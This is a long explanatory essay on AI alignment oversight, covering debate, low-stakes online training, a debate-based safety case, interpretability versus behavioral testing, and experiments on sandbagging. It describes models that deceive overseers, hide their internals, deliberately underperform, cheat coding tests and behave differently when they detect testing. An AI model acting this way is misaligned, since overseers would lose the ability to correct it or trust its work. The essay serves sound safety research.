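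An inspector of a finished model may face a capable opponent that has had time to prepare. In relaxed adversarial training, the inspector at first faces only the training algorithm, which makes small local changes and does not plan. If the check for myopia works during that early period, a scheming model never forms, so it doesn't matter that the check would fail against one. This depends on the check being harder to fool than to satisfy. Nobody had tested that in 2020, and the answer will differ for each tool and property.

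Choosing between the two designs is therefore difficult. Inspection between rounds keeps the test fairly reliable but may come too late, while training on the verdict comes early but gradually makes the test less reliable. Periodic inspection takes less of the overseer's time, but it becomes useless if training produces models so hard to read that none of them ever passes. Relaxed adversarial training takes more oversight and makes models more likely to pass, whether or not they should.

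How well either design works also depends on what the model learns to do. In approval-based amplification, M is trained directly to win a human's approval, so it may learn to fool that human, to withhold facts during an inspection, or to obscure its own internals where it is gaming the approval. But the same training might make M a more helpful assistant to the inspector. Hubinger lists both possibilities and doesn't say which he expects to dominate.

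### Debaters who inspect each other

In debate, the opposing debater does the inspecting. Hubinger adds two things to the game between Alice and Bob. The first is cross-examination, in which Bob can question a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate and the judge reads the answers. It is mainly meant to strengthen the argument that debate can settle hard questions. With it, a judge limited to quick computations can in theory reach the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read.

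He then gives the debaters transparency tools. Alice can examine the internals of an earlier copy of Bob, and she wins the debate if she shows the judge evidence that Bob is deceptive or otherwise dangerous. Unlike in the optional variant from 2018, the tools are part of the plan, and the debaters look for bad intentions towards the humans.

In theory, this arrangement has an advantage over both forms of amplification. Alice and Bob are the same model, so the inspector is never much weaker than what it inspects, and trying to win gives it an incentive to inspect carefully. But Hubinger saw two serious obstacles.

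One of them is working out what the debaters should look for. The opening speaker can choose the answer that is easiest to defend, which leaves the second speaker, Bob, to argue for something it may not believe. Bob's role therefore involves some dishonesty, and a check that flagged every insincere statement would flag Bob in every debate. The judge needs a condition that permits this but still excludes a model that deceives its trainers. One such condition is that the model cares only about the current episode, since Bob could argue insincerely for the sake of this debate without any plans beyond it. Hubinger expected this kind of myopia to be hard to verify.

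The other question is how the debaters would learn to inspect each other. They have to learn how to read another network, that doing so wins debates, and what counts as bad. If they are looking for deception, examples of successful detection require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Hubinger considered training the debaters on non-myopic models, which would be less dangerous to produce on purpose. But rewarding one debater for finding long-range aims in its opponent also rewards the opponent for hiding them. He was unsure how this would work out and thought it would depend on the details of the training procedure.

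Concealment threatens debate in much the same way as it threatens relaxed adversarial training. The problem may be worse in debate, because the debaters are skilled at persuasion and each benefits directly from passing the other's inspection.

### Who attached the tools

One objection is that the survey found transparency tools in all eleven proposals because its author had put them there. Hubinger acknowledges this, asking readers to treat each entry as "a particular version of the approach that I selected for analysis", not one its creators would endorse. In the 2018 papers, looking inside the model was optional at most.

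The objection is right that the survey doesn't show the original proposals relied on interpretability without saying so, since the versions that rely on it are Hubinger's. It does less to weaken the claim that the proposals would have needed something like interpretability. Hubinger added the tools because he believed that good feedback alone doesn't keep a deceptive model from forming, and that belief has to be judged separately.

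Still, Hubinger doesn't argue that nothing else could replace transparency tools. Two of the proposals in his survey, reinforcement learning with transparency tools and amplification with intermittent oversight, list adversarial testing next to the tools, and he never examines how well either would work with adversarial testing alone. He also restricted the survey to ways of building advanced AI directly with machine learning, and he expected many more proposals to follow. So a pattern across all eleven can't by itself establish a rule for proposals in general.

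Many of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's survey share a structure, which matters in judging how much weight to give the number eleven. Rohin Shah, who was drafting a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out in the survey's comments that seven of them combine a recursive feedback scheme (amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling) with a technique for robustness (transparency tools, relaxed adversarial training or intermittent oversight by a competent supervisor). Two more combine a non-recursive scheme with such a technique. Only microscope AI and STEM AI don't fit the pattern.

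Nine of the eleven proposals repeat the same argument for interpretability, so they aren't independent reasons to believe it is needed. The argument is that any feedback scheme needs some protection against bad aims, and that this protection has to include looking inside the model. Hubinger's own replies fit this reading. Most of the other proposals he could think of recombined the same parts, such as recursive reward modeling with intermittent oversight, and he left them out because they would add little.

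Shah's description also places the dependence on transparency tools in the robustness technique, which developers could in principle replace without changing the feedback scheme. The two parts aren't wholly separate, because the feedback scheme also trains the assistant that helps the inspector, so a weak scheme would weaken the inspections. But someone who thinks a black-box technique can provide robustness need not object to amplification or debate. They disagree with Hubinger about what the robustness technique has to include.

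Another reader objected that the phrase "transparency tools" was vague throughout, and that someone has to specify what success means for such a tool, which can go wrong in the same ways as specifying the training objective. The complaint is justified, because the jobs in the table range from noticing any kind of search inside a network to predicting whether an agent will ever cause a catastrophe, and no tool in 2020 could do any of them reliably. Hubinger had listed interpretability as an open problem for this reason.

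### How the claim spread

One early reader readily accepted Hubinger's claim, drawing a diagram of the survey's building blocks and concluding that transparency tools, relaxed adversarial training and amplification were tied as the most generally useful. Hubinger repeated the claim to the Future of Life Institute while introducing microscope AI, saying that all of these approaches need some ability to look inside models and learn what they know.

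By 2022, the claim that every proposal needed transparency tools had become a premise in arguments for putting more money and people into interpretability. One advocate of such investment checked each proposal in the survey and found that all of them relied on these tools. Three have the tools in their titles, five use relaxed adversarial training, and intermittent oversight, microscope AI and STEM AI are described as needing the tools. The count is right as a reading of the survey, but for the five it also assumes that relaxed adversarial training requires access to a model's internals. That assumption holds for deceptive models if no one finds another trustworthy source of evidence.

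The same advocate then imagined seven breakthroughs and asked which proposals each would make workable. The most ambitious was a full understanding of any neural network. The others were reading off a model's goal, detecting lies without fail, verifying myopia, finding what a model believes it has observed, detecting whether it has a model of human beings, and finding what it believes about how training differs from use. Several of these address particular gaps in the survey. For example, finding what a model believes it has observed would let an overseer search for a belief that would make the model turn against its overseer, such as "I have now seen the factors of RSA-2048", without having to produce the factors.

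Most of the scenarios assume tools that work almost perfectly, and the advocate conceded that this may be unrealistic. A lie detector that is right 99 percent of the time would be a remarkable achievement, but a 1 percent error rate might still be too great a risk with a system powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

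## The reply that overseeing outputs is enough when single mistakes are tolerable

An error rate of 1 percent is too high only where single errors can do lasting harm. Suppose an AI system maintains a company's software and takes 10,000 actions a month, of which 100 are bad. If engineers can undo each bad action in half an hour, the repairs take 50 hours, which may be acceptable given the other 9,900 actions. Now suppose ten of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, perhaps because they erase the only copy of some records. If errors fall at random, the chance that at least one of these ten is bad is almost 10 percent. A deceptive model could make all ten bad and get everything else right. Its error rate would then be 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate that seemed acceptable.

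The best case for overseeing outputs alone therefore concerns uses in which people can undo every mistake, or at least absorb it.

### Why continued training can replace a worst-case guarantee

The clearest version of the argument is in Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behavior over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. This condition is demanding because it requires, among other things, that no AI system in the world can quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from humans.

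In a low-stakes setting, where single mistakes are tolerable, developers can use online training, which means they keep training the system on the decisions it actually faces. They don't need to anticipate the tricky ones. For example, a model might behave well until it reads the factors of RSA-2048, which no tester can show it in advance. If somebody publishes the factors and the model misbehaves, the overseer marks its outputs as bad, and the next round of training changes the model. Any harm it does in the meantime is small by assumption.

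Continued training also removes most of the reward for pretending. If correction never stopped, the robot on the three-by-three board could reach its own target only once before training changed it, however long it had waited. One of Hubinger and colleagues' three conditions for deception was that the model expects the threat of correction to end. Online training removes this expectation unless the model can end the correction by its own actions, which the low-stakes condition rules out.

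Christiano also states the goal mathematically, as a total loss, compared with an aligned system, on the order of ρk√T. Here ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, k is the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has trained on what happened, and T is the total number of decisions. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks the longer the system stays in use. With ρ = 1 and k = 10, and ignoring constant factors, the total loss is about 1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and about 10,000 after a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. But if ρ is the loss of everything people care about, the formula allows that loss many times over, so it gives no guarantee against it.

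The proof measures how much value each decision loses, assuming the system behaves perfectly afterward. These losses add up to the whole gap between the actual system and an aligned one, so a training method that keeps the average loss low also keeps the total low. The standard theorem about such methods covers simpler learning problems than training a neural network. Christiano argued informally that something similar should hold for networks, and the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with this.

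The proof also assumes an objective that puts the right value on every output. Christiano knew that nobody could compute such values, since the effects of some decisions take years to appear. He had introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he expected a solution to need something like "knowing what the model knows", which is informed oversight. He also thought a low-stakes world could still be dangerous. Every big change would have to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, and people who couldn't understand those steps might gradually lose control.

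The reply to Hubinger is that developers don't have to establish that a model isn't deceptive if the overseer can recognize bad outputs and a small number of them can't do lasting damage. A deceptive model would either act on its aims and be corrected, or never act on them and do no harm. One later reviewer of the essay thought existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved.

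### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out the argument for a particular kind of system. A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one particular use. The four researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and one of them, Irving, had co-written the original debate paper. They call their work a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques.

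The system is an AI agent, somewhat more capable than humans, that does AI research inside the company that developed it. It works in isolation on one question at a time and returns something like a research paper. The main danger is sabotage, for example through false results. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect human judges to be less biased about the rest. Their argument makes four claims:

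1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. More exactly, it has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

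Debate could limit errors by reaching the same answers as a procedure that would lay out every possible argument and counterargument about a question and have a judge settle each line. The full procedure would take far too long to run, but Buhl and colleagues suppose that its answers would nearly always be true. If Alice gives an answer that the full procedure would reject, some line of objection defeats it, and a skilled Bob will choose that line and win. False answers therefore lose, and training makes them rarer. Some errors remain because training never reaches the equilibrium exactly.

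An error would count against this limit whatever its cause, so nobody would have to find out whether it came from confusion or from a plan to deceive.

The same debates continue when the agent is in use, testing its actions and answers, and developers regularly retrain it on the results. The finished paper gets a more thorough check. A version of the agent trained as a checker debates it several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. An agent that had pretended during training would therefore face the same debates and retraining afterwards.

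For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent used every error to do as much harm as it could. They then compare the number of errors that the limit allows with the number that successful sabotage would take. Suppose, for illustration, that a run contains 2,000 actions, the limit is 0.1 percent and sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run at the limit then contains two errors on average. If errors are independent, about one run in 20,000 contains ten or more.

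The calculation is much less reassuring for a deceptive model, whose errors needn't be independent. It could make ten errors in every fifth run and none in the other four, which keeps the average at two. It wouldn't have to coordinate between runs, since choosing at random to sabotage one run in five has the same effect. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, which an average over many runs doesn't establish. Retraining during a run and checking the final paper might solve this problem if they catch the errors that matter. Developers can also limit what an untrusted model can do, which makes more uses low-stakes.

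The four claims rest on a longer list of assumptions:

| Claim | What has to be true | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Good play | Strong debaters exist that need only realistic amounts of computing | A mathematical proof, if researchers can find one |
| Good play | Training can find them in a realistic time and doesn't settle on something worse | Weak evidence from simpler games |
| Good play | The agent can't manipulate how training changes its weights | An assumption that it isn't extremely superhuman |
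| Good play | The agent tries its best strategies instead of holding back | None yet |
| Few errors | Nobody can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find | A new form of debate, which needs a proof |
| Few errors | Step-by-step arguments lead to the truth | Theory, though some research judgment may not fit such arguments |
| Few errors | Human judges have no large systematic bias, and the AI that simulates them is accurate | Trial debates, and tests of the simulator's ability to deceive |
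| Few errors | Small inaccuracies don't change the answer | None yet, though the new form of debate would give no answer in such cases |
| Stable error rate | Retraining is frequent enough and reaches every copy | A check that developers have set it up correctly |
| Tolerable errors | Developers have thought of every serious threat, and each takes many bad actions | Analysis with outside experts |
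| Tolerable errors | Separate runs can't build on one another, and developers follow the procedure | Resets between runs and outside verification |

Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgment to be among the hardest of these to secure. Later experiments with AI judges have had mixed results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that a model trained against an AI judge learns to fool it and that adding an opponent reduces this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal, but only on questions with checkable answers. The result in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) casts doubt on a plan in which a weaker AI stands in for the human.

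### A model that holds back

A bigger problem with the sketch is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain behavior so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob knows a decisive objection to a false claim of Alice's but raises it in only one debate out of a million. Over 100,000 training debates, there is about a 10 percent chance that he ever raises it. Reinforcement learning works only on the model's own attempts, so if he never raises the objection, training can't reinforce it, and he appears to the developers to have reached the limit of his ability.

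The chain of reasoning then fails at its first step, because the limit on errors applies only to debaters who play nearly as well as they can, and Bob doesn't. Continued training doesn't restore the limit, because it too reinforces only what the model tries. The low-stakes argument depends on bad outputs getting bad marks, and Bob's silence prevents that.

Still, the sketch requires something easier to define than what Hubinger asked for. An overseer who inspects a model for deception has to say what deception looks like inside a network. Buhl and colleagues need only evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, which they call an exploration guarantee. When Bob holds back, he loses debates he could have won, so one could in principle measure how far his score falls below the best he could get. The guarantee helps only if the judge rewards the right things, since more exploration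 against a bad reward would produce better ways of fooling the judge.

Nobody knew how to get such a guarantee in 2025, and Buhl and colleagues wrote that they "strongly expect that novel whitebox techniques will be necessary". They listed six early ideas. Two of them analyze the network itself. One uses interpretability to estimate whether training stopped because the model had reached its best play or because it hadn't explored, and the other looks for structure in the weights which suggests that some extra training data would raise the reward a lot. The other four could mostly rely on scores:

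- Developers could train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- They could let a model they trust make many attempts, keep the best, and use that as a minimum for what the agent should find in training.
- They could study models built to hold back, and argue from them that this one is unlikely to be doing so.
- They could keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that she hadn't been holding back.

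Interpretability is therefore still the expected solution to one problem in the sketch. Its role is narrower than in Hubinger's survey, because the overseer no longer has to identify the model's goals. But a judge who only watches debates can't provide the guarantee, and without it the limit on errors can't be relied on if the model is deceptive.

### Attempts to stop models from holding back

But black-box methods have had some success. *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, relies mostly on changes to the training data. Developers can start by training the model to imitate good human work, so that if it later holds back, it does visibly worse than it did before. They can also train several different AIs on the best attempt that any of them makes. For debate, the main suggestion is to insert flaws into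 arguments and train the debaters to point them out. The only listed method that uses the model's internals disturbs them at random, and it hadn't helped in earlier experiments.

All of these methods need a source of good behavior other than the model. Humans can insert only flaws they know about, and a capable debater might point out all of those while staying silent about flaws it is confident no human would find. Redwood Research hoped that the model would sometimes misjudge which flaws humans knew. Training could use each mistake, which might make the model hold back less in general and so reveal still more. In Redwood's earlier experiments, with models that performed badly unless they saw a password, training on good examples usually removed the habit, even for somewhat different tasks. Reinforcement learning worked more slowly, which is some evidence against a rapid chain reaction.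 *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* reports great uncertainty about how hard the problem is, with little hope in some domains and good prospects in others.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested countermeasures on models they had built to hold back. In one experiment they trained a mid-sized model to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw a sign of a safety test. Its programs passed about 65 percent of tests without the sign and about 20 percent with it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded passing programs recovered the ability if the habit was weak, but not if it was strong.

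An outside AI given only the code and a short justification could reliably tell this model from smaller models that were bad at the task. Adding random noise to the weights also exposed the model, because moderate noise briefly improved its results where it had been holding back. About 100 steps of training on correct examples from a smaller model restored its full ability.

A black-box monitor worked very well in this case. But Jang and colleagues call the result "encouraging but expected", since their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do it through narrow training that further training could easily undo. A model that came to underperform on its own might not reason openly about it, and the habit might be harder to remove. Removing the habit also required correct examples, which the researchers could select by checking whether programs passed their tests. In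 debates about questions that no human can answer, nobody has a list of the objections that Bob should have raised.

Jang and colleagues also looked for the behavior in leading models of the time, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models rarely underperformed to avoid being changed when the prompt said only that they were in training, but some did when it also gave them reasons and a strategy. In another test, twelve models could discover the training set-up by reading files. An AI judge classified about 18 to 23 percent of those trials as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files revealed. They conclude that many models can reason about holding back but seldom do so consistently. The files were written to provoke the behavior, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary training.

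Debate may be a harder case than writing code. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a small model to accept false claims about health but still catch false claims about other subjects, then rewarded it for catching false claims on every subject. The model recovered more slowly when the judge was less reliable. Even with a perfect judge, it was catching only about three quarters of the false health claims when training ended, though it was still improving. A model that had not learned to accept such claims had levelled off near 90 percent.

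A second experiment used full debates between models instructed to underperform on health questions. Recovery slowed as the debates got longer, because progress on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14 percent of the training questions. The models weren't hiding their ability cleverly, and the judges often penalized them for trying to hide it. When health questions made up half of the training questions, the models improved equally fast on health and on other subjects. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a similar failure of progress to carry over between tasks when a model underperforms on only some of them.

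Brown and colleagues used small models and multiple-choice questions and tested no countermeasures. If their explanation is right, it partly favors the low-stakes plan, because online training uses the questions the agent actually gets and so depends less on generalization. But the questions where sabotage would matter most may still be a small share of these, and a debate about a research paper would be long and have an imperfect judge.

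### Mistakes that nobody notices in time

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument fails for high-stakes uses, where retraining would come too late, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably fall into this class. One possible extension is to run the debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any. In the nearer term, they hope that early, carefully restricted systems could do alignment research in a low-stakes setting and so help make later systems safe.

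A year later, three of the four examined that hope with a new colleague in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) and found a serious problem. They consider a program in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. They assume that the agents are not scheming, so the program faces none of the sabotage that the debate sketch was meant to prevent. The program ends with an estimate of the probability that the next system is scheming, and a company deploys that system if the estimate is low enough.

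Every step towards the estimate can look low-stakes, because colleagues can repeat a flawed experiment or withdraw a mistaken paper. But if the errors add up to a falsely reassuring estimate, the company may deploy a dangerous system before anybody finds them, and it may be unable to undo the deployment. This resembles Christiano's world in which things go wrong in many small pieces that people don't understand.

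People can't be counted on to notice the errors, because much alignment research consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which humans judge in systematically flawed ways. Their example of such an error is the luminiferous ether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists corrected themselves because they could run more experiments and nothing terrible happened while they were wrong. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a possibly dangerous AI to see whether it betrays them. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much the results tell them.

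Combining the results is another such task. Suppose ten papers each find that the next system isn't scheming, and each had a 30 percent chance of missing scheming if it was there. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in a way that would mislead every one of them, the chance that all ten would miss it is at least 10 percent. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share such assumptions, possibly without anyone knowing which ones.

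Continued training can't remove errors that the overseer doesn't recognize. Bowkis and colleagues think online training is a promising way to keep an agent's performance steady between training and use. But if human approval is a poor guide to correctness, more training on approval favors the mistakes that reviewers miss. In the study by Wen and colleagues, models similarly became better at getting wrong answers accepted. Debate and recursive reward modeling may help by splitting a hard judgment into easier ones, but experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Debate is also better suited to chains of deduction than to collections of related probabilities.

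The argument is conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how often such errors would occur. The lapses they cite in current systems are mostly easy to catch. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time by default. Automated research also works in some areas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures, but public benchmarks or automated tools can measure all of them. The paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

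A defender of the low-stakes approach could answer that the company should also make the next system's deployment restricted and reversible, so that it can correct a wrong estimate. This works as long as the restrictions hold against the new system, but somebody has to judge whether they will hold before deploying it, using the same kind of evidence.

Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Bowkis and colleagues include measurements of a model's internals, honesty tests and experiments on weaker models among the substitutes that researchers have to interpret. One of their examples of evidence that can be wrong together is two papers that use the same interpretability technique.

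## Whether looking inside gives a stronger guarantee than testing behavior

In a low-stakes setting, a developer can wait for a model to misbehave and then retrain it. If a single mistake could be a disaster, the developer has to know beforehand how the model will behave in new situations. There is a short argument that testing can't be enough to establish this.

### Models that pass the same tests

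1. A set of tests shows how a model behaves on the inputs in that set.
2. An honest model could have a deceptive twin, which gives the same outputs on all of those inputs and behaves differently on some others.
3. A verdict based only on the outputs must then be the same for both models.
4. So any procedure that approves the honest model because of its test results will also approve the twin.

The argument that looking inside gives a stronger guarantee depends on tests covering only some of the possible inputs. A model that behaved well on every input it could ever receive would be safe whatever its aims. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, so no developer will ever test them all.

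Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved a version of this in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. The theorem assumes that the tests cover a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to clues about whether they are being tested, and that there are two models that act alike throughout the tested set but differ outside it. Both models are then equally likely to produce any given record of test results, so anyone who sees only the records can do no better than guess which model produced them, however many times the same tests are repeated.

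The proof is a few lines long because the third assumption guarantees that the twin exists. The theorem shows what follows if training could produce either model, but not how likely training is to produce the bad one. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and thinks behavioral tests are valuable for finding faults. He also notes that the result could fail if something about the way networks learn determines how they behave on inputs outside the tests.

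Behavioral tests could miss a model that recognizes test questions, passes them to a built-in copy of an honest model, and handles everything else in some other way. Nobody thinks current models work like this. But if people are confident of that only because they have watched how models behave, their confidence has the same gap as the tests. If their confidence comes from a belief about what training tends to produce, then the argument for relying on tests depends on that belief, and someone needs to state and defend it.

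*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) contains a small, real example of the problem. The researchers trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to decide from a professional biography whether the person was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that used gender would give the same answers on that data as one that used profession. The researchers then tested their classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9% of the time. In the group where it did worst, it got 24.4% of the professions right.

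They repaired the classifier without using any balanced data. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into simpler components, called "features", that people can often interpret. They read samples of text that activated each of the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, including some that promoted words associated with women. Switching off those 55 raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. After further training on the same one-sided data, accuracy on profession reached 93.1%, about as good as a classifier trained on correct labels from the balanced set.

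The network's internals contained information that the labeled examples couldn't provide. But a tester with a few labeled biographies of female professors would also have noticed the problem, with less work. Looking inside has a clear advantage only when nobody can get such examples. This could happen with very capable models, since the answers an overseer approves and the answers that are good may be the same in every case people can check.

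It was also easy to tell which features had to do with gender. One of the researchers later considered a harder case, telling apart a classifier that labels statements as true and one that labels them as what smart people would believe. Finding the influential features would probably still work, but sorting them might fail, because a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart people" may be as hard to tell apart as the two classifiers. There might still be clues, since it would be suspicious if, for example, the classifier used an estimate of how clever the questioner is to decide its answer.

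### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.03%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing this, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03%. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses. The actual number may be zero, but showing with the same confidence that the model fails at most about once in ten million uses would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

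This calculation assumes the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use. It gives no information about inputs unlike the tests, and it doesn't apply to a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

Testers can do better than random sampling by searching for failures. In Christiano's example, where the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a search finds 16 failures in a day and 24 in a year. Each new failure takes about as long to find as all the earlier ones together, so a thousand machines searching for a year find only about ten more than one machine does. Suppose developers test on one machine for a year, then run a million copies of the model for another year, and each copy runs into failures as quickly as the search did. Users will come across 44 failures, 20 of which the developers never saw. Nobody knows whether real failures follow this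 pattern, but if they do, users will keep finding failures that testing missed.

Developers can also try to make tests so similar to real use that the model can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro derived a limit on how much the model's behavior can differ between the two. If I is the amount of information that the model's surroundings give it about whether it is in a test, and V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of action, then V is at most √(2I). A model that can't tell the difference at all has I = 0 and must behave the same way in both.

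In the simplest case, the model gets a single clue about whether it is being tested. If the clue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, then by the formula the probability of a harmful action can be up to 10 percentage points higher in use than in tests. Keeping the difference below 0.03 percentage points would require the model to guess correctly less than 50.015% of the time.

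This guarantee doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, and it gives developers a good reason to make their tests realistic. But the limit is very strict, and it applies to the model's average behavior. If the published factors of RSA-2048 turned up in one use out of a million, they would change the average by at most one part in a million. That counts as almost nothing in the formula, even if the model does something catastrophic in that one case.

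### What could supply the missing evidence

If tests can't tell an honest model from its twin, the overseer needs either other evidence or an assumption that makes the twin unlikely. Interpretability could provide that evidence, but the argument from identical behavior doesn't show that it is the only option. Developers might argue that training favors honest models, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn. They might also restrict the model to uses where the twin can do little harm, which is the low-stakes plan. *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes two routes to transparency besides interpretability: using opaque components to build agents whose workings people can follow, and replacing present-day machine learning with a kind of AI that is easier to understand.

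The case for interpretability in particular needs a reason to expect that an inspection would find something, and Christiano gave one in 2018. He argued that training strengthens a part of a network only because of what that part contributes on the training data, so a part that never does anything in training can't become intelligent. A malign failure uses the model's intelligence, so he concluded that it must use parts of the network that were also active during training, though under different conditions.

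An overseer who accepts this doesn't have to consider every input the model might receive, because the relevant machinery has to appear on the training data and can be studied there. Christiano thought the model must also, in some sense, be checking during training whether the conditions for bad behavior hold. The humans in his alien-breeding example solve problems because they fear for their lives, so the fear should be visible during their ordinary work. The reasoning doesn't cover benign failures, such as a vision system misreading a smudged road sign, because these don't need any intelligence and can come from a part of the network that did nothing in training.

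One reader thought Christiano was assuming that models can't behave intelligently in unfamiliar situations. Christiano replied that he meant only that whatever makes the model intelligent must do something on the training data. The argument is plausible on that reading, but it doesn't show how much the overseer would learn by watching.

Hubinger gives a reason to expect less from looking inside a model. In a passage quoted in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he points out that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plans for doing so. It may have concluded that doing good work under supervision is a sensible way to gain influence, and it can work out the rest when the time comes.

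This doesn't refute Christiano, because the machinery that would eventually plan the betrayal is still active during training. But an honest model also has a planner and uses it for the same tasks. An inspector would have to work out what the planning is for, which is harder than detecting a plot. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* makes a similar point about individual features. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that just recognizes guns well.

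### Amodei, Nanda and the standard of proof

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that developers will need to see inside advanced models. He had co-written the 2018 papers on amplification and debate and was now running the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that external behavior is unreliable evidence because testers are trying to detect deceit, and that questioning a model about it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

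He acknowledged that there was a long way to go. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, those features covered at most about 3 percent of the medium-sized model's concepts.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied the same year in a personal capacity. He had once thought interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but he now rejected that view. He objected that people held testing to a standard they didn't apply to interpretability, which he thought had problems as deep as testing's. Current tools miss some things and misdescribe others. Researchers can't easily measure their progress because nobody knows the correct explanation to compare theirs with. Networks seem to contain a few clean mechanisms and many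 messy special cases, and Nanda only guessed that deception would be among the clean ones. Most of the good results came from small or old models, and a capable model might learn to make its internals unreadable.

Nanda was most pessimistic about showing that something is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception is informative, but an inspector who finds none may have missed it, and Nanda didn't know whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 percent of a network would be enough to rule it out. In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested running only the 99.9 percent that people understand and discarding the rest. Nanda disagreed as long as "understand" has its current meaning, because an explanation built with today's tools can include details that nobody has examined. He said he might agree under a stricter meaning, but would still worry that a superhuman model could hide something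 in the parts people thought they understood. Another reader accepted the idea in principle but noted that published explanations covered only around 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model they set out to explain.

Nanda therefore wanted interpretability to be one layer in a portfolio of imperfect defenses. If tests miss a tenth of dangerous models, a scan misses three tenths, and their errors are unrelated, the two together miss only 3 percent, so even a mediocre scan is well worth having. But if the scan catches only models that the tests would also catch, the combination still misses a tenth. Interpretability could also improve the tests themselves, for instance by changing the model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. Nanda also listed ways to improve tests without looking inside the model, such as asking many copies that can't coordinate the same question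 and checking their answers for inconsistencies.

Amodei and Nanda disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Amodei never claimed that interpretability was the only defense, and Nanda edited his essay when he noticed this. They did disagree about whether a scan can become reliable. Nanda stressed that his doubts were a forecast, and he was especially unsure what thousands of AI researchers might achieve.

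One reader raised a good objection in defense of the double standard. If a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results on every test, more effort spent on those tests won't distinguish them. The problems Nanda listed for interpretability might be just as bad in practice, but they make the task difficult, not impossible in principle. The weights, together with the program that runs them, determine what the model does on every input, including inputs nobody has tried, so anyone who has the weights could in principle work out what the tester can't learn.

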